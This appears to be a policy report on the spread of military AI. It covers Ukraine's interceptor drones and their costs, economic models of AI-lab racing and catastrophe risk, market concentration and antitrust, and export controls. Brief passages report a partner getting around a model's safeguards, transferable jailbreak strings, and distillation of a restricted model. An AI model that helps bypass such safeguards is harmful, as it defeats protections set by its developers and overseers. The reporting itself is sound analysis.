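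Interceptors may miss more often than President Zelenskyy suggests. Russia launched about 166 Shahed-type drones a day in December 2025, according to *December 2025 Updated Analysis of Russian Shahed-type UAVs Deployment Against Ukraine* (Anokhin, 2026). In May 2026 it launched 242 a day, according to the Konrad-Adenauer-Stiftung (2026), a German political foundation. Ukraine was receiving 1,500 interceptors a day, or six to nine for each of these drones. It would need fewer than two per drone if the success rate were above 60%, as Zelenskyy has claimed. Many of the extra interceptors probably went to front-line units that hunt smaller drones, or into storage, but a lower success rate may also explain part of the surplus.

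Still, Ukraine's defence as a whole clearly improved. Ukrainian air force reports analysed by the Konrad-Adenauer-Stiftung show that the number of long-range drones Ukraine failed to stop fell from 1,077 in October 2025 to 671 in March 2026, and the number of places hit fell from 979 to 515. By the foundation's count, Ukraine stopped 91.5% of long-range drones in May. The Kyiv Independent's *As Russia turns to jet-powered drones, Ukraine scrambles for new interceptor tech* puts the peak interception rate at around 95%.

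Russia responded by putting jet engines on its Shahed drones. The propeller-driven Shahed flies at up to about 185 kilometres per hour and the newer jet models at 500 to 600, while the fastest Ukrainian interceptors typically reach 300 to 400, according to ABC News' *Drones outpace Ukrainian defenses as manufacturers race to build new interceptors* (2026). Russia launched about 450 of the faster drones in June and 2,850 in August, according to Ukrainian military data cited in The Straits Times' *Ukraine races to counter Russia's jet-powered drone attacks*.

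Ukraine's published interception rates then developed as follows. They cover all its defences, including fighter aircraft, guns and jamming.

| Period in 2026 | Propeller drones stopped | Jet drones stopped |
|---|---|---|
| Early September | not given | about 60% |
| October | 89% | 66% |
| 1–10 November | 91% | 83% |
| 22–28 November | 91% | 77% |

The September rate comes from Antena 3's *Ucraina doboară până la 80% din dronele rusești cu reacție* and the October rates from UA.News' *Defense forces shot down more than 4,800 Russian drones in October 2026* (2026). The November rates come from Interfax-Ukraine's *Defense Forces neutralize over 3,000 Russian attack UAVs* and UNN's *The General Staff reported how many Russian aerial targets were shot down*. All these rates are Ukrainian military claims or rely on them, and they don't always agree. The Institute for the Study of War, an American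 research group, put the rate for jet drones at 74 to 77% in mid-October, well above the official figure for the month.

The change also did more damage than is clear from the rates alone. At the foundation's interception rate of 91.5%, about 640 of the nearly 7,500 drones Russia launched in May got through. In October, more than 1,600 of about 6,500 did. In late November, over 300 a week were still getting through, about twice the weekly number in May.

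It isn't clear how much of the autumn recovery was due to interceptor drones. Defence24's *Ukrainians found a way to deal with Russian jet-powered drones* (2026) describes better organised interceptor units as the likely explanation, but notes that Ukraine hasn't given one. Fighter aircraft also played a significant role, according to The Kyiv Independent's *Ukraine intercepting more Russian Geran-4 jet-powered drones, General Staff says*. By September a shortage of air-to-air missiles was forcing some pilots to use cannons, at the risk of flying into the debris.

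AI could matter more against jet-powered drones than it did against propeller drones. An interceptor flying at 350 kilometres per hour takes about six and a half seconds to close the last 300 metres when it chases a propeller-driven Shahed from behind. It can't catch a jet that way. In a head-on attack, the interceptor and the jet approach each other at about 850 kilometres per hour and close the same distance in 1.3 seconds, which leaves a human pilot almost no time to correct a mistake. The Straits Times reports that both automated and manually flown interceptors have made successful head-on attacks, but that the technique needs more work before large-scale use.

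AI could plausibly help interceptors more than the drones they chase. A power station doesn't move, so an attacker can hit it using coordinates alone, whereas an interceptor has to get within metres of a fast-moving target that may turn. But Russia is also automating its drones, and has begun fitting them with systems that detect an approaching object and accelerate.

### The cost exchange

As with attack drones, the average cost of a hit is the interceptor's price divided by its success rate. C4ISRNET gives prices of $3,000 to $5,000 for an interceptor drone, slightly over $1 million for a NASAMS air-defence missile and over $3 million for a Patriot missile. It also cites a CSIS figure of as little as $35,000 for a Shahed. The Molniya, a simpler Russian drone for use near the front, cost about $1,500 in May 2026, according to Libertad Digital's *Ucrania dispara su eficiencia en defensa aérea*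 (2026). The table uses Zelenskyy's 60% success rate for interceptor drones and assumes 90% for the missiles.

| Attack drone | Defender uses | Average cost per kill | Cost per dollar of attack drone |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shahed, $35,000 | Interceptor drone | $5,000–8,300 | $0.14–0.24 |
| Shahed, $35,000 | NASAMS missile | $1.1 million | $32 |
| Shahed, $35,000 | Patriot missile | $3.3 million | $95 |
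| Molniya, $1,500 | Interceptor drone | $5,000–8,300 | $3.30–5.60 |

The result for Shaheds holds even if interceptors usually miss. A $5,000 interceptor that hit only 15% of the time would cost less per kill than the drone it destroyed. Some interceptors are also cheaper than the table assumes, such as the Sting, at about $2,300.

Decoys reduce the defender's advantage. Of the 5,131 Shahed-type drones that Anokhin counted in December 2025, only 3,065 were strike drones. A defender who couldn't tell these from decoys would have to shoot down about 1.7 drones for each strike drone, at a cost of up to $14,000. That is still less than the price of a Shahed, but better classification would save money.

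The cheapest drones give the attacker a cost advantage. Ukraine says it stopped 91% of the 7,947 Molniya and Lancet drones that Russia launched from 29 October to 4 November. A Lancet can cost up to $68,000 and is well worth an interceptor, but a Molniya costs less than most of the drones sent to stop it. Ukraine's military didn't say how it stopped them, and jamming or gunfire may have been cheaper than interceptors.

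Jet-powered drones make the calculation less certain. Interceptors fast enough to catch them cost an estimated $20,000 to $70,000, according to Antena 3, or about $33,000 to $117,000 per kill at the same 60% success rate. An air-to-air missile, by comparison, costs about $1 million. The Ukrainian company F-Drones hopes to sell a fast interceptor for about $7,000. An anonymous engineer told The Kyiv Independent that his team's faster prototypes cost little more than its current models, while the jets cost Russia much more than propeller drones. If such prices hold in mass production, the defender's advantage will return.

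These ratios leave out the damage a drone would have done and the size of each side's budget. Even a Patriot can be worth firing at a drone that threatens a power station. Just Security reports that Ukraine's military spending is less than half of Russia's, so if Ukraine spent a dollar for each Russian dollar, it would run out of money first.

Interceptor drones are far too slow to stop ballistic missiles, but they help indirectly by saving scarce air-defence missiles for that job. Even so, UA.News' *Ukraine intercepts 70% of jet-powered drones* (2026) recounts that Zelenskyy told the BBC in November that Ukraine was critically short of Patriot missiles. Better software might help Ukraine waste fewer of them, but it can't substitute for the missiles Ukraine lacks.

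### Which competition produced the interceptors?

Competition was important, but it was among drone makers rather than generative AI developers. According to dev.ua, by December 2025 the defence ministry had contracts with more than ten interceptor makers, and combat units could choose some models themselves through an online marketplace. Units can order a different model when one fails, so makers learn quickly what works at the front.

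Combat is a much better test of an interceptor than its maker's claims. Eight Ukrainian firms said last winter that their interceptors were ready for jet drones, but combat proved them wrong (Mukhina, 2026, *Combat shows speed alone can't catch Russia's jet-powered drones*). At a military trial in July, many prototypes were hard to control at speeds that sometimes exceeded 400 kilometres per hour, and some crashed. Zelenskyy has said that more than 60 companies are working on the problem but only a handful have shown results.

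The government also directed much of the effort. The head of Brave1 says it began funding work against jet drones in the summer of 2025, a year before they arrived in large numbers. By October 2026, 22 teams were developing high-speed interceptors, 12 of them with Brave1 funding, and seven types were in use, according to UA.News' *Ukraine is using seven types of interceptor drones against Shahed jet drones*. Despite a year's warning and many competing firms, Ukraine fell behind for several months.

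Very little of this depended on rivalry between OpenAI, Google and Anthropic. The early interceptors grew out of hobby drones and used commercially available parts. Their cameras and motors would have cost much the same even if only one company had sold chatbots. The Konrad-Adenauer-Stiftung describes Ukraine's success as technical but "above all" industrial, which fits the evidence. Language models may have saved engineers some time writing flight software or building simulators, and competition probably made the models better and cheaper. But the main delays came from controlling aircraft at high speed, building enough of them and training pilots.

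Supplier competition mattered more in satellite communications. Many fast interceptors need Starshield, SpaceX's military satellite service. When restrictions disrupted it from 14 to 24 October, the interception rate for jet drones fell from 77% to about 74%, according to Antena 3. That small fall could be ordinary variation. But Ukraine depends on Starshield for air defence, and Zelenskyy said he didn't know who had made the political decision to restrict it.

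### Why missile defence can alarm a rival

A state that can block retaliation has less to fear from starting a war. This is the nuclear form of the security dilemma. For example, suppose a country has 30 missile interceptors, each with an independent 80% chance of destroying a warhead.

If its rival attacks first with 100 single-warhead missiles, the interceptors can engage 30 and destroy about 24. The other 76 arrive, so the defence is almost useless. If the country instead strikes first and destroys 90 of the rival's missiles on the ground, it can fire three interceptors at each of the remaining ten. Each missile then has a 0.2³, or 0.8%, chance of getting through, and the chance that at least one arrives is about 8%. The rival would therefore see the defence mainly as preparation for a first strike, whatever the country intended.

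The United States and the Soviet Union accepted this logic in the Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty of 1972, which tightly limited missile defences. The United States withdrew from the treaty in 2002. AI could make the problem worse by helping interceptors distinguish warheads from decoys, or satellites find mobile launchers before they fire. But the example assumes that a first strike destroys 90% of the rival's missiles. If James Fearon is right that a well-prepared state can hide and move its weapons, such a strike would probably be very hard to achieve against a major nuclear power.

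Interceptor drones pose no such threat to nuclear forces. The fastest fly at about 600 kilometres per hour, or 0.17 kilometres per second, while a warhead from an intercontinental missile arrives at several kilometres per second. They could still weaken a state that relies on drones to deter attack. Iranian drones did billions of dollars' worth of damage in the Persian Gulf in 2026, and American bases there brought in Ukrainian interceptors and specialists, according to The Kyiv Independent. If those defences work well, Iran's enemies have less to fear from its drones and may be more willing to attack it. Whether the defences make the region safer depends on whether Iran or one of its enemies would otherwise start the next war.

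### Can interceptors become attack weapons?

Some interceptors are already built to attack as well as defend. In August 2026 Ukraine's military received the Alexa Spatium, a jet interceptor that its defence ministry describes as built to destroy airborne, ground and surface targets. It can fly to preset coordinates or under direct guidance, and its warheads include a shaped charge, which is usually meant for armour. UNN's *The Defense Forces have received the first Ukrainian jet interceptor “Alexa Spatium”* adds that it fits in a pickup truck. A neighbouring country couldn't tell from a stockpile of these interceptors whether they were meant for defence or attack.

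The guidance software can also be used for attack, since a program that keeps a drone in the centre of a camera image could do the same with a truck. It would need some retraining. The simulator that van Hamersveld and colleagues used ended a flight whenever the interceptor went below 10 metres, so their network never learned to dive at the ground. Retraining is a fairly small obstacle for a team that already has the simulator, aircraft and engineers.

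The reply is that a short-range defence around a city or power station gives its owner little help in attacking anyone. Small quadcopter interceptors have very short flight times, so they can't go far beyond what they protect, and crews tied to a shared radar picture can't easily follow an advancing army. Using interceptors to attack also makes little economic sense, because an army that wants to destroy trucks can already buy cheaper weapons, such as the $1,500 Molniya attack drone. Interceptors therefore add little to the threat its neighbours face.

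This reply is convincing for slow, short-range interceptors. It is weaker for fixed-wing and jet models, which have a longer range and can carry different warheads. It fails for ballistic missile defence of cities, because that could protect a country from nuclear retaliation. Defending missile silos is less alarming, since it helps a country's deterrent survive an attack but leaves its cities as exposed as before.

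## Would a market with fewer developers be safer?

Rivalry between AI companies makes capable models cheaper, gives some companies a reason to publish their weights, and makes it harder for any one company to refuse a military customer. A government worried about these effects might prefer fewer developers. Several economists have modelled how the number of firms affects innovation and accidents, but their models do not include foreign armies, so their results cover only part of the question.

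### Do companies with rivals innovate faster?

Philippe Aghion and four colleagues gave the best-known answer in *Competition and Innovation: An Inverted-U Relationship* (2005). They argued that more competition speeds innovation up to a point, then slows it, because it encourages firms level with their rivals to innovate but discourages firms that are behind.

Suppose an industry has two firms. If one is a step ahead, it earns 100 and the other earns nothing. If the firms are level and compete gently, each earns 40, so pulling ahead is worth 60 and catching up 40. If level firms compete fiercely, each earns 10, so pulling ahead is worth 90 and catching up 10. Fiercer competition therefore makes level firms race harder but gives a firm that falls behind little reason to try. The industry also spends more of its time with one firm ahead and the other barely trying, and once competition is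 fierce enough, this outweighs the extra effort of level firms.

Aghion and colleagues tested this using data on listed British firms from 1973 to 1994. They measured competition by profit margins and innovation by patents, and found the predicted inverted U. But in 2013, Aamir Hashmi repeated the test with American data and found a mildly negative relation between competition and innovation.

The leading AI companies look like the level firms in this theory, since they keep overtaking one another, so merging them would probably weaken their incentive to innovate. However, Aghion and colleagues measured the amount of innovation without distinguishing patents for offensive technology from patents for defensive technology.

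### Speed and safety with two firms and with six

*The GPT Dilemma* and similar work treat racing mainly as a problem between states. Bueno de Mesquita, Dziuda and Polborn (2026), in *The AGI Race and Existential Risk*, model a race between companies to build artificial general intelligence. Each company divides scarce resources between speed, which improves its chance of finishing first, and safety, which lowers the chance that its system causes a catastrophe. They find that when a fixed pool of resources is split among more companies, more of it goes to speed and a catastrophe becomes more likely.

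A simplified example, with functions and numbers that are not from their paper, illustrates this. Suppose *n* equal firms share a fixed pool of resources. Each spends a share *x* of its resources on speed and the rest on safety. A firm's chance of winning is proportional to its spending on speed, and if it wins, the chance of catastrophe equals its own *x*. The winner earns 100 if there is no catastrophe. If there is one, every firm loses 100, whether or not it won. When each firm chooses its best response to the others, *x* = (*n* − 1) / (3*n* − 1).

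| | Two firms | Three firms | Six firms |
|---|---|---|---|
| Share of resources spent on speed | 20% | 25% | 29% |
| Chance of catastrophe | 20% | 25% | 29% |
| Expected payoff to each firm | 20 | 0 | −18 |
| Payoff to a firm that quits while the others carry on | −20 | −25 | −29 |

With six firms, each expects to lose from the race but would lose more by leaving it, because the others could still cause a catastrophe. Dziuda gives the same explanation in an article by UChicago Harris (2026), the University of Chicago's policy school. This reasoning may help explain why some AI executives warn about the technology while hurrying to build it. *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (2025) uses a different method and also finds conditions, which it calls the "suicide region", in which firms race despite expecting to lose money.

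Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues define the critical market size as the number of firms at which the expected payoff turns negative, which is three in the example. They find that giving every firm more resources always brings AGI sooner, but that the effect on the risk of catastrophe reverses at this size.

Adding impatience to the example gives one possible reason. Firms that expect to gain from AGI hurry to get the gain sooner, while firms that expect to lose have some reason to stall. Extra resources shorten the race in both cases, so firms gain less by hurrying or stalling. At one fairly low discount rate, doubling every firm's resources cuts the risk from 21.4% to 20.8% with two firms and raises it from 28.5% to 28.9% with six. These changes are much smaller than the effect of the number of firms, though other assumptions could make them larger.

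Limiting computing power could backfire in a market with very few firms, because they would have less to spend on safety. Dziuda suggests limiting the number of competitors and then supporting the ones that remain. The model also provides an argument for a cautious government-backed project that would encourage private companies to slow down.

### How much would removing one laboratory help?

Gan (2026) quantifies a similar race in *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI*. The model covers a "takeoff period" that starts when AI can automate machine learning engineering and ends when it surpasses human scientists in every field. Each laboratory chooses what share of its computing power to spend on making models more capable. Going slower gives safety research more time, but a laboratory that arrives late is less likely to win a commercial prize.

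A laboratory accepts another month of delay only if the delay cuts the total danger by enough. With *N* laboratories, Gan's threshold for that cut is *Nr* + *κ*(*N* − 1)*π*, where *r* is the monthly discount rate, *κ* measures how much a head start helps in winning the prize, and *π* is the prize's share of what the industry stands to gain. The threshold rises with *N* because each laboratory counts a smaller part of the danger it adds and has more rivals to take the prize from.

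| | Danger a month's delay must remove | Computing power spent on capability | Length of takeoff | Chance of catastrophe |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Two racing laboratories | 5.0% | 11% | 28 months | 53% |
| Three racing laboratories | 8.3% | 50% | 18 months | 75% |
| Four racing laboratories | 10.6% | 95%, the maximum | 15 months | 81% |
| Three under a common speed limit | 0.25% | 0.06% | 69 months | 6% |

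The same formula gives about 14% for six laboratories, which would presumably also race at the maximum speed.

Going from three laboratories to two cuts the risk by 22 percentage points, while a common speed limit cuts it by 69. If only one of the three slows to that speed, the risk falls to 57%, a reduction about a quarter as large as the limit would achieve. On these figures, reducing the number of developers is a poor substitute for a rule that binds all of them.

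The figures are scenario inputs more than findings about the world. Gan took the 75% risk from a worked example by the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, and set the strength of the contest so that three laboratories would spend half their computing power on capability. With a starting risk of 25%, a common speed limit still cuts the risk, but by only 21 percentage points.

Gan also assumes that each laboratory has its own chips, so when the number of laboratories falls from three to two, the third laboratory's chips disappear. A real merger would combine them. In Gan's model, quadrupling the computing power used for research doubles its pace, so a merger of three equal laboratories could work about 1.7 times as fast as any of them did alone. The merged laboratory would have no domestic rival to hurry it, but it could still go faster if it feared a foreign one.

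Models differ on whether more firms make a race more dangerous. In an earlier model by Polborn (2025), one of the three economists behind the 2026 paper, the danger comes from having at least two competitors, and further competitors reduce recklessness. Both kinds of model imply that going from two developers to one could matter a great deal, but they differ on whether going from six to three would help.

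### Releasing too early, or waiting too long

*AI Safety and Competition* (Choi, Jeon and Menicucci, 2026) models two firms that each have an AI system that may be unsafe. Each firm can release its system immediately or test it first and release it later. A firm that releases early keeps a larger share of the market.

For example, suppose a safe system serving the whole market earns 100 per period, an unsafe one costs its owner 900, and 12% of systems are unsafe. Releasing without testing then has an expected value of 0.88 × 100 − 0.12 × 900, or −20. If testing is perfect, a monopolist would test first.

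Now suppose there are two firms with independent risks. If only one releases early and both systems turn out to be safe, that firm keeps 80% of the market instead of 50%. Both systems are safe 77% of the time, so releasing early is worth 0.77 × 30, or about 23, in the next period. This is more than the loss of 20, so each firm releases early even if its rival waits. When both release early, they share the market and the risk, and each is 10 worse off than if both had tested.

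If an early firm kept only 70% of the market, its later gain would be about 15. That is less than the 20 it would lose by releasing early while its rival waits, but more than the 10 it would lose if the rival released early too. Each firm would then release early only if it expected the other to do so. Choi and colleagues call this a race driven by "fear of missing out".

Competition can also make firms wait too long. If two firms' systems have the same risks and testing is poor, each firm can learn whether its own system is safe by watching the other's release. Each prefers to let the other go first, so neither may release a system even when they would jointly gain if one did.

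A monopolist wouldn't necessarily release its system at the right time either. In the same model, a monopolist that captures a third of the system's benefits releases it too early if it pays for less than a third of the harm. Legal liability therefore affects safety even when there is only one developer.

### What these models would need to cover military spread

In these models, harm comes from an unsafe system that a company builds or releases by mistake. The spread of military AI can do harm even when the system works as its maker intended, so the models would need several additions before they would be much use for studying it.

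To apply to military AI, the models would need to include a harm that depends on who obtains a copy of an AI system. In the example with six firms, a catastrophe hurts every developer, so each has some reason for restraint. But a company whose AI system helps a distant army bears little of the harm. Buyers also need only one willing supplier, so the least careful developer matters more than the average one. The models would also need to include foreign developers, armed forces that differ in how well they can use AI, and governments that respond to one another.

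These additions could reverse some of the results. In Gan's model, if every laboratory published its findings immediately, none could get ahead, and all would slow to a common speed limit. Gan points out that the findings would also reach foreign rivals, an effect the model leaves out. Immediate publication, which does the most to slow the race between companies, would therefore also give foreign armed forces the most to work with.

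### Would anyone pay for defensive inventions?

Even if rivalry speeds up innovation, companies will mostly invent things they can sell, and many of the benefits of defence go to people who don't pay for it. A company that builds a tool to repair a widely used open-source program, for example, protects thousands of organisations that may never become its customers.

Suppose a company can afford only one of two projects, each costing 20. A sales assistant is worth 60 to its users, who pay 30 for it. A repair tool is worth 200 to society, but the company can collect only 10. The company builds the sales assistant, and more competitors wouldn't change that. Rivals could even make the repair tool less attractive to build by copying it and pushing its price down.

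Companies have financial reasons to invest in some kinds of defence. Banks buy protection for their own networks, and a software company with insecure products may lose customers. *Market Incentives for AI Safety Investment* (Tsoy, 2026) describes several firms, such as travel agencies, that use one supplier's language model and pay when it makes mistakes. An agency that makes its own version safer cuts its costs and takes business from the others, so competition leads the agencies to spend more on safety than would maximise their combined profits. The supplier may spend too little, because it isn't fully paid for improvements that help all of them.

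Tsoy's model covers ordinary errors such as bad advice, not catastrophes. *When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?* (2025) argues that fierce competition should lead AI companies to spend considerable sums on preventing many kinds of accident, but that they neglect research on rare catastrophic ones. Companies will therefore probably protect paying customers well and everyone else too little. Private protection may also divert attackers to easier targets, which helps the buyer without making the country safer.

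In most of the defensive successes of the past two years, rivalry helped produce the general technology or the competing designs, but somebody with a defensive purpose had to pay to put them to defensive use. Mythos's ability to find software flaws came from improvements that also help sell coding assistants. Ukraine's interceptors had a government buyer and public funding, and DARPA paid teams to repair open-source code.

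A company that served most of the market might have a stronger incentive to invest in making everyone's software safer, because it would collect more of the benefit. But it would also lose fewer customers if it did nothing. There's no good evidence on which effect would matter more in AI, and a government can pay for defence whether the market is concentrated or competitive.

### The case for national champions

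Supporters of large national companies say that frontier AI is too expensive to divide among many firms. Training costs have been rising several-fold a year, and three laboratories that each train a similar model use three times as much money and electricity as one. These supporters argue that a country that breaks up its largest companies gives up its lead. The notes Mark Zuckerberg brought to a 2018 Senate hearing included an early version of this argument, that breaking up Facebook would strengthen Chinese companies.

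A few large companies may also be easier to supervise. A government can place inspectors in three laboratories more easily than in thirty, and a rich company can afford better security against spies.

The argument from cost is fairly strong at the frontier, but Gan's assumption about computing power suggests diminishing returns to size. A merged laboratory with three times the chips would progress much less than three times as fast. It would also lose the variety of approaches that separate teams try.

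The argument about supervision is weaker, because a government can more easily enforce rules against a company it could do without. If one company supplied most of the economy and the armed forces, officials would hesitate to close it or delay its next model. The Pentagon needed more than seven months to replace Claude, although other companies were willing to supply it. A sole developer would also know far more about its systems than its inspectors did, and they would have no comparable company to check its claims against. Rival states might be more tempted to sabotage a single dominant American laboratory.

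### The case against concentration

Jack Corrigan made CSET's case for a contestable market. He warned that in a concentrated market, established companies use their power to promote their own products and hold back newcomers, so the country misses ideas the newcomers would have developed. His argument fits the inverted U if the leading companies face too little competitive pressure, but at the frontier they currently seem to face plenty. The argument is stronger for cloud computing and advanced chips, which every AI developer needs and far fewer companies supply.

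In *An Antimonopoly Approach to Governing Artificial Intelligence*, Tejas Narechania and Ganesh Sitaraman describe AI as layers, from chips and cloud computing up to models and applications. They argue that a company with power in one layer can use that power against firms in another layer that depend on it. They favour tools that governments have long used for railways and utilities, such as requiring a company to serve all customers on equal terms or keeping it out of a neighbouring business. They also propose public alternatives to private suppliers.

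Many of these tools wouldn't add any frontier developers. A rule that cloud companies must treat all AI laboratories equally would make it easier to compete without forcing anyone to publish a model. The choice between concentration and spread is therefore less stark than supposed, because a country can have fair access to computing power and still have only a few companies with dangerous models.

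Sitaraman had earlier argued, in *The National Security Case for Breaking Up Big Tech* (2020), that concentration can make a country less secure. Large technology companies with business in China may be exposed to pressure from Beijing, and a government with few suppliers may pay more for worse products. The American arms industry offers a partial test of this argument. The Pentagon reported in 2022 that the number of its main aerospace and defence contractors had fallen from 51 to 5 since the 1990s, and warned about the effects on supply and innovation. The economists Rodrigo Carril and Mark Duggan studied the mergers and found less competitive bidding, but no clear rise in the cost of large weapons systems.

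### When everyone depends on the same model

If many organisations use one model, the same flaw can affect all of them at once. In July 2024, a faulty update from the security company CrowdStrike crashed about 8.5 million Windows computers and disrupted airlines, hospitals and banks. That was an accident, but an enemy who found a way to manipulate a model used across a government could choose when to exploit it.

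Suppose ten ministries use the same model, which has a 5% chance each year of a serious failure. They all fail together about once in 20 years. If they use five models with independent 5% risks, two ministries to each model, all ten fail together only about once in three million years. The average number of ministries affected each year is the same, but the chance that at least one model fails rises from 5% to 23% a year.

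Variety therefore helps a great deal when ministries can take over one another's work, but it's a drawback when an intruder needs only one way in, for example because all ten ministries store their secrets on a shared network.

The calculation also assumes that the models' flaws are unrelated. Models from different companies learn from similar data and often run on the same chips and clouds, and distillation may copy some of a model's weaknesses as well as its abilities. In 2023, Andy Zou and colleagues found that strings of text designed to break the restrictions of small open models also worked on ChatGPT and Google's Bard. Several suppliers may therefore give less protection than they would if their models' flaws were unrelated. Choi and colleagues add that similar technologies make premature release more likely, because a firm gains more from moving first when both systems are likely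 to be safe. A government that wants variety should check how the models differ before counting suppliers.

### Antitrust cases and national security

In *How Will National Security Considerations Affect Antitrust Decisions in AI?* (2020), Cullen O'Keefe examined how security concerns had affected past American antitrust cases. He wrote it for GovAI, an AI governance research centre then based at Oxford. He found few if any clear cases in which the government had used antitrust law to pursue unrelated security goals. When security arguments did affect a case, they tended to favour treating the company more leniently.

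The history of the telephone company AT&T shows that such arguments don't always succeed. In the 1950s the Defense Department opposed breaking up AT&T because it did important military work, and a 1956 settlement left the company whole. In 1981 Defense Secretary Caspar Weinberger asked the government to drop another case against it. The Justice Department went ahead, and AT&T broke up in 1984.

The 1956 settlement also required AT&T to license its existing patents for free. Martin Watzinger and colleagues later found that this led to more inventions that built on those patents, mainly by young and small companies outside the telephone equipment business. This is good evidence that forcing a dominant company to share technology can speed up innovation. But foreign engineers could already read the patents, which were public, whereas model weights are secret and give anyone who receives them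 a working system.

The Institute for Security and Technology, an American think tank, has raised the concern that break-ups or orders to share data could spread sensitive capabilities. The risk depends on what a remedy transfers. Splitting a cloud business from an AI laboratory need not create another copy of a model. Splitting the laboratory itself could leave two companies with the same weights, one of them with a new and inexperienced security team. An order to share training data or user conversations could help a competitor build a similar model, and would put the data in another place that spies could target.

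Courts can limit some of this risk. In September 2025 a federal judge ordered Google to share some of its search data with competitors, but only with those that met security standards and posed no risk to national security. A similar condition could apply to an AI company, though it would be harder to enforce for model weights because a stolen model keeps its capabilities, while search data goes out of date. Security concerns are therefore a strong reason to choose remedies carefully, but a much weaker reason to exempt AI companies from antitrust law.

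### Would Chinese models fill the gap?

Foreign armed forces can already download models from China. Reducing the number of American developers would do little to stop those models from spreading and would not remove copies already downloaded.

Having fewer developers could affect when better models appear. Suppose that several competing American developers would reach a new capability in 12 months, and that Chinese companies would publish an equally good model four months later. A single American developer would take 15 months if it were a fifth slower, or 10 months if combining everyone's chips made it a fifth faster.

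| | American model | Chinese open model | American lead |
|---|---|---|---|
| Several American developers | Month 12 | Month 16 | 4 months |
| One slower developer, with Chinese companies following it | Month 15 | Month 19 | 4 months |
| One slower developer, with independent Chinese progress | Month 15 | Month 16 | 1 month |
| One faster developer, with independent Chinese progress | Month 10 | Month 16 | 6 months |

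Concentration delays the spread of military AI only if Chinese companies depend on following the American leader. If they make progress by themselves, a slower American industry has less time to prepare its defences, and foreign forces get the capability just as soon. Chinese companies appear to rely on both distillation and their own research, so the truth is probably between these cases. Removing two of three American developers wouldn't end distillation, since one good model is enough to copy from.

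Having fewer developers could matter more for abilities that open models lack, such as the hardest browser attacks in the tests of Kimi K3. If only one American model could carry out these attacks, instead of three, attackers would have fewer accounts to abuse and fewer sets of weights to steal. But this benefit would last only until an open model caught up, and several companies could achieve much of it by restricting access to their models, as OpenAI and Anthropic already do for their strongest cyber tools.

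A concentrated American industry might help Chinese developers gain users. An American company without domestic rivals could raise its prices or drop its cheapest models, and customers in other countries could turn to Qwen or DeepSeek. More customers would then build tools around Chinese models, and small armed forces could use those tools too.

American market structure would matter more if Chinese companies stopped publishing their best weights. Some may do so if they reach the frontier.

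## Which policies could slow the spread and keep the defensive gains?

Governments can limit the AI that reaches foreign armed forces without reducing the number of AI companies. They can restrict who uses the strongest models, who gets the chips to train them, and what their own militaries do with them. To work, a policy has to block a route that armed forces actually use to get models, whether downloading, paid access, distillation or theft. Its value also depends on how much it burdens defenders and competing companies, and how long it works before rivals catch up.

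### Trusted access

Under trusted access, a developer gives its most capable model, or a less restricted version of it, only to vetted users. Project Glasswing, which gave selected companies early use of Claude Mythos Preview, is the best-known example. The policy stops outsiders from buying access and makes distillation harder, because they can't send the model prompts. It doesn't stop anyone from stealing the weights or downloading a rival's open model.

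Anthropic chose the Glasswing partners, but the US government soon became involved in deciding who could use the company's models. On 12 June 2026 it imposed export controls on two newer models: Mythos 5, and Fable 5, a version with extra safeguards for public use. According to *White House lifts export control on Anthropic* (Gold, 2026), a partner that CNN identified as Amazon had found a way around Fable's safeguards to reach Mythos-level abilities. Anthropic replied that the method was simple and that other public models had similar weaknesses. The controls barred all foreign nationals from using the models, including Anthropic's own employees, so the company switched both models off for its customers. Two weeks later the government allowed selected "trusted" American organisations to use Mythos 5, and on 30 June it lifted the controls.

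Anthropic had agreed to look for security risks, work with the government on releasing future models and report malicious activity, according to Hindustan Times' *US lifts restrictions on Anthropic's Fable, Mythos AI models, restoration begins tomorrow*. The White House also asked OpenAI to limit GPT-5.6 to a few approved partners at first. OpenAI's Sam Altman accepted the need for testing but objected to "the government picking the customers".

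Altman has a commercial interest in choosing the approved users himself, but his objection is reasonable. The government was fighting Anthropic in court at the time, and a list of approved users gives officials another way to reward or punish companies. Developers aren't neutral either. Anthropic started with some of the world's largest software producers, while a volunteer who maintains a small but important program is worth little to it as a customer. A government probably knows better which hospitals and power companies are essential to the country. Published criteria and a right of appeal would help, whoever chooses.

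Nationality is an especially crude way to decide who gets access. The June order was meant to contain a weakness, but it kept these models from allied defenders and, in practice, from most American ones. If Anthropic was right, attackers could find the same weakness elsewhere.

The head start also depends on how soon any developer releases the capability to the public. Suppose three companies reach the same capability in months 0, 1 and 2, and restrict it to vetted users for six, four and one months respectively. They release it to the public in months 6, 5 and 3, so anyone who wants to misuse or distil it has to wait only three months. The first company loses sales by restricting access until month 6, but the last three months of its restriction add nothing to the head start.

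A short period of public access may be enough for distillation. Michael Kratsios, the White House's science and technology director, has said that Moonshot distilled Fable to develop Kimi K3, according to Just Security's *Antitrust Uncertainty and AI Security Collaboration*. If he is right, Moonshot did so very quickly, since it released K3 in July and Fable had been unavailable for more than half of June. K3 still failed at the hardest browser attacks in government tests. Fable's safeguards may have kept those abilities out of its answers, or Moonshot may have started from a weaker model.

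### Export controls on model weights

The US Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) published its "AI Diffusion Rule" in January 2025, in the last days of the Biden administration. The rule tightened export controls on advanced chips and, for the first time, required licences to export the weights of certain advanced closed models. It did not cover the weights of open models, so foreign armed forces could still download them.

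A licence requirement doesn't deter people who steal model weights. The control would mainly have affected companies that wanted to run their own models in foreign data centres, though it could have given the government some influence over how well those companies protected the weights.

On 13 May 2025, two days before companies had to start complying with parts of the AI Diffusion Rule, the Trump administration announced that it was withdrawing the rule and told officials not to enforce it (Thompson Hine, *Commerce Rescinds Biden Administration's AI Diffusion Rule*, 2025). BIS formally rescinded the rule in November 2026, which removed the control on model weights (Holland & Knight, *Controls In The Cloud*, 2026).

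The United States therefore had no general export control written for model weights at the start of December 2026, although the government had shown in June that it could restrict a named model within days. The lack of a general control is probably a modest loss, because companies already have strong commercial reasons not to hand over a closed model's weights, and better protection against spies and dishonest employees would do more to prevent theft than an export licence.

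### Export controls on chips

Chips are easier to control than model weights, because few factories make them and nobody can copy one over the internet. But the United States has both tightened and loosened its chip controls. In January 2026, the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (2026) replaced a presumption of refusal with case-by-case review for licences to export certain chips to China and Macau.

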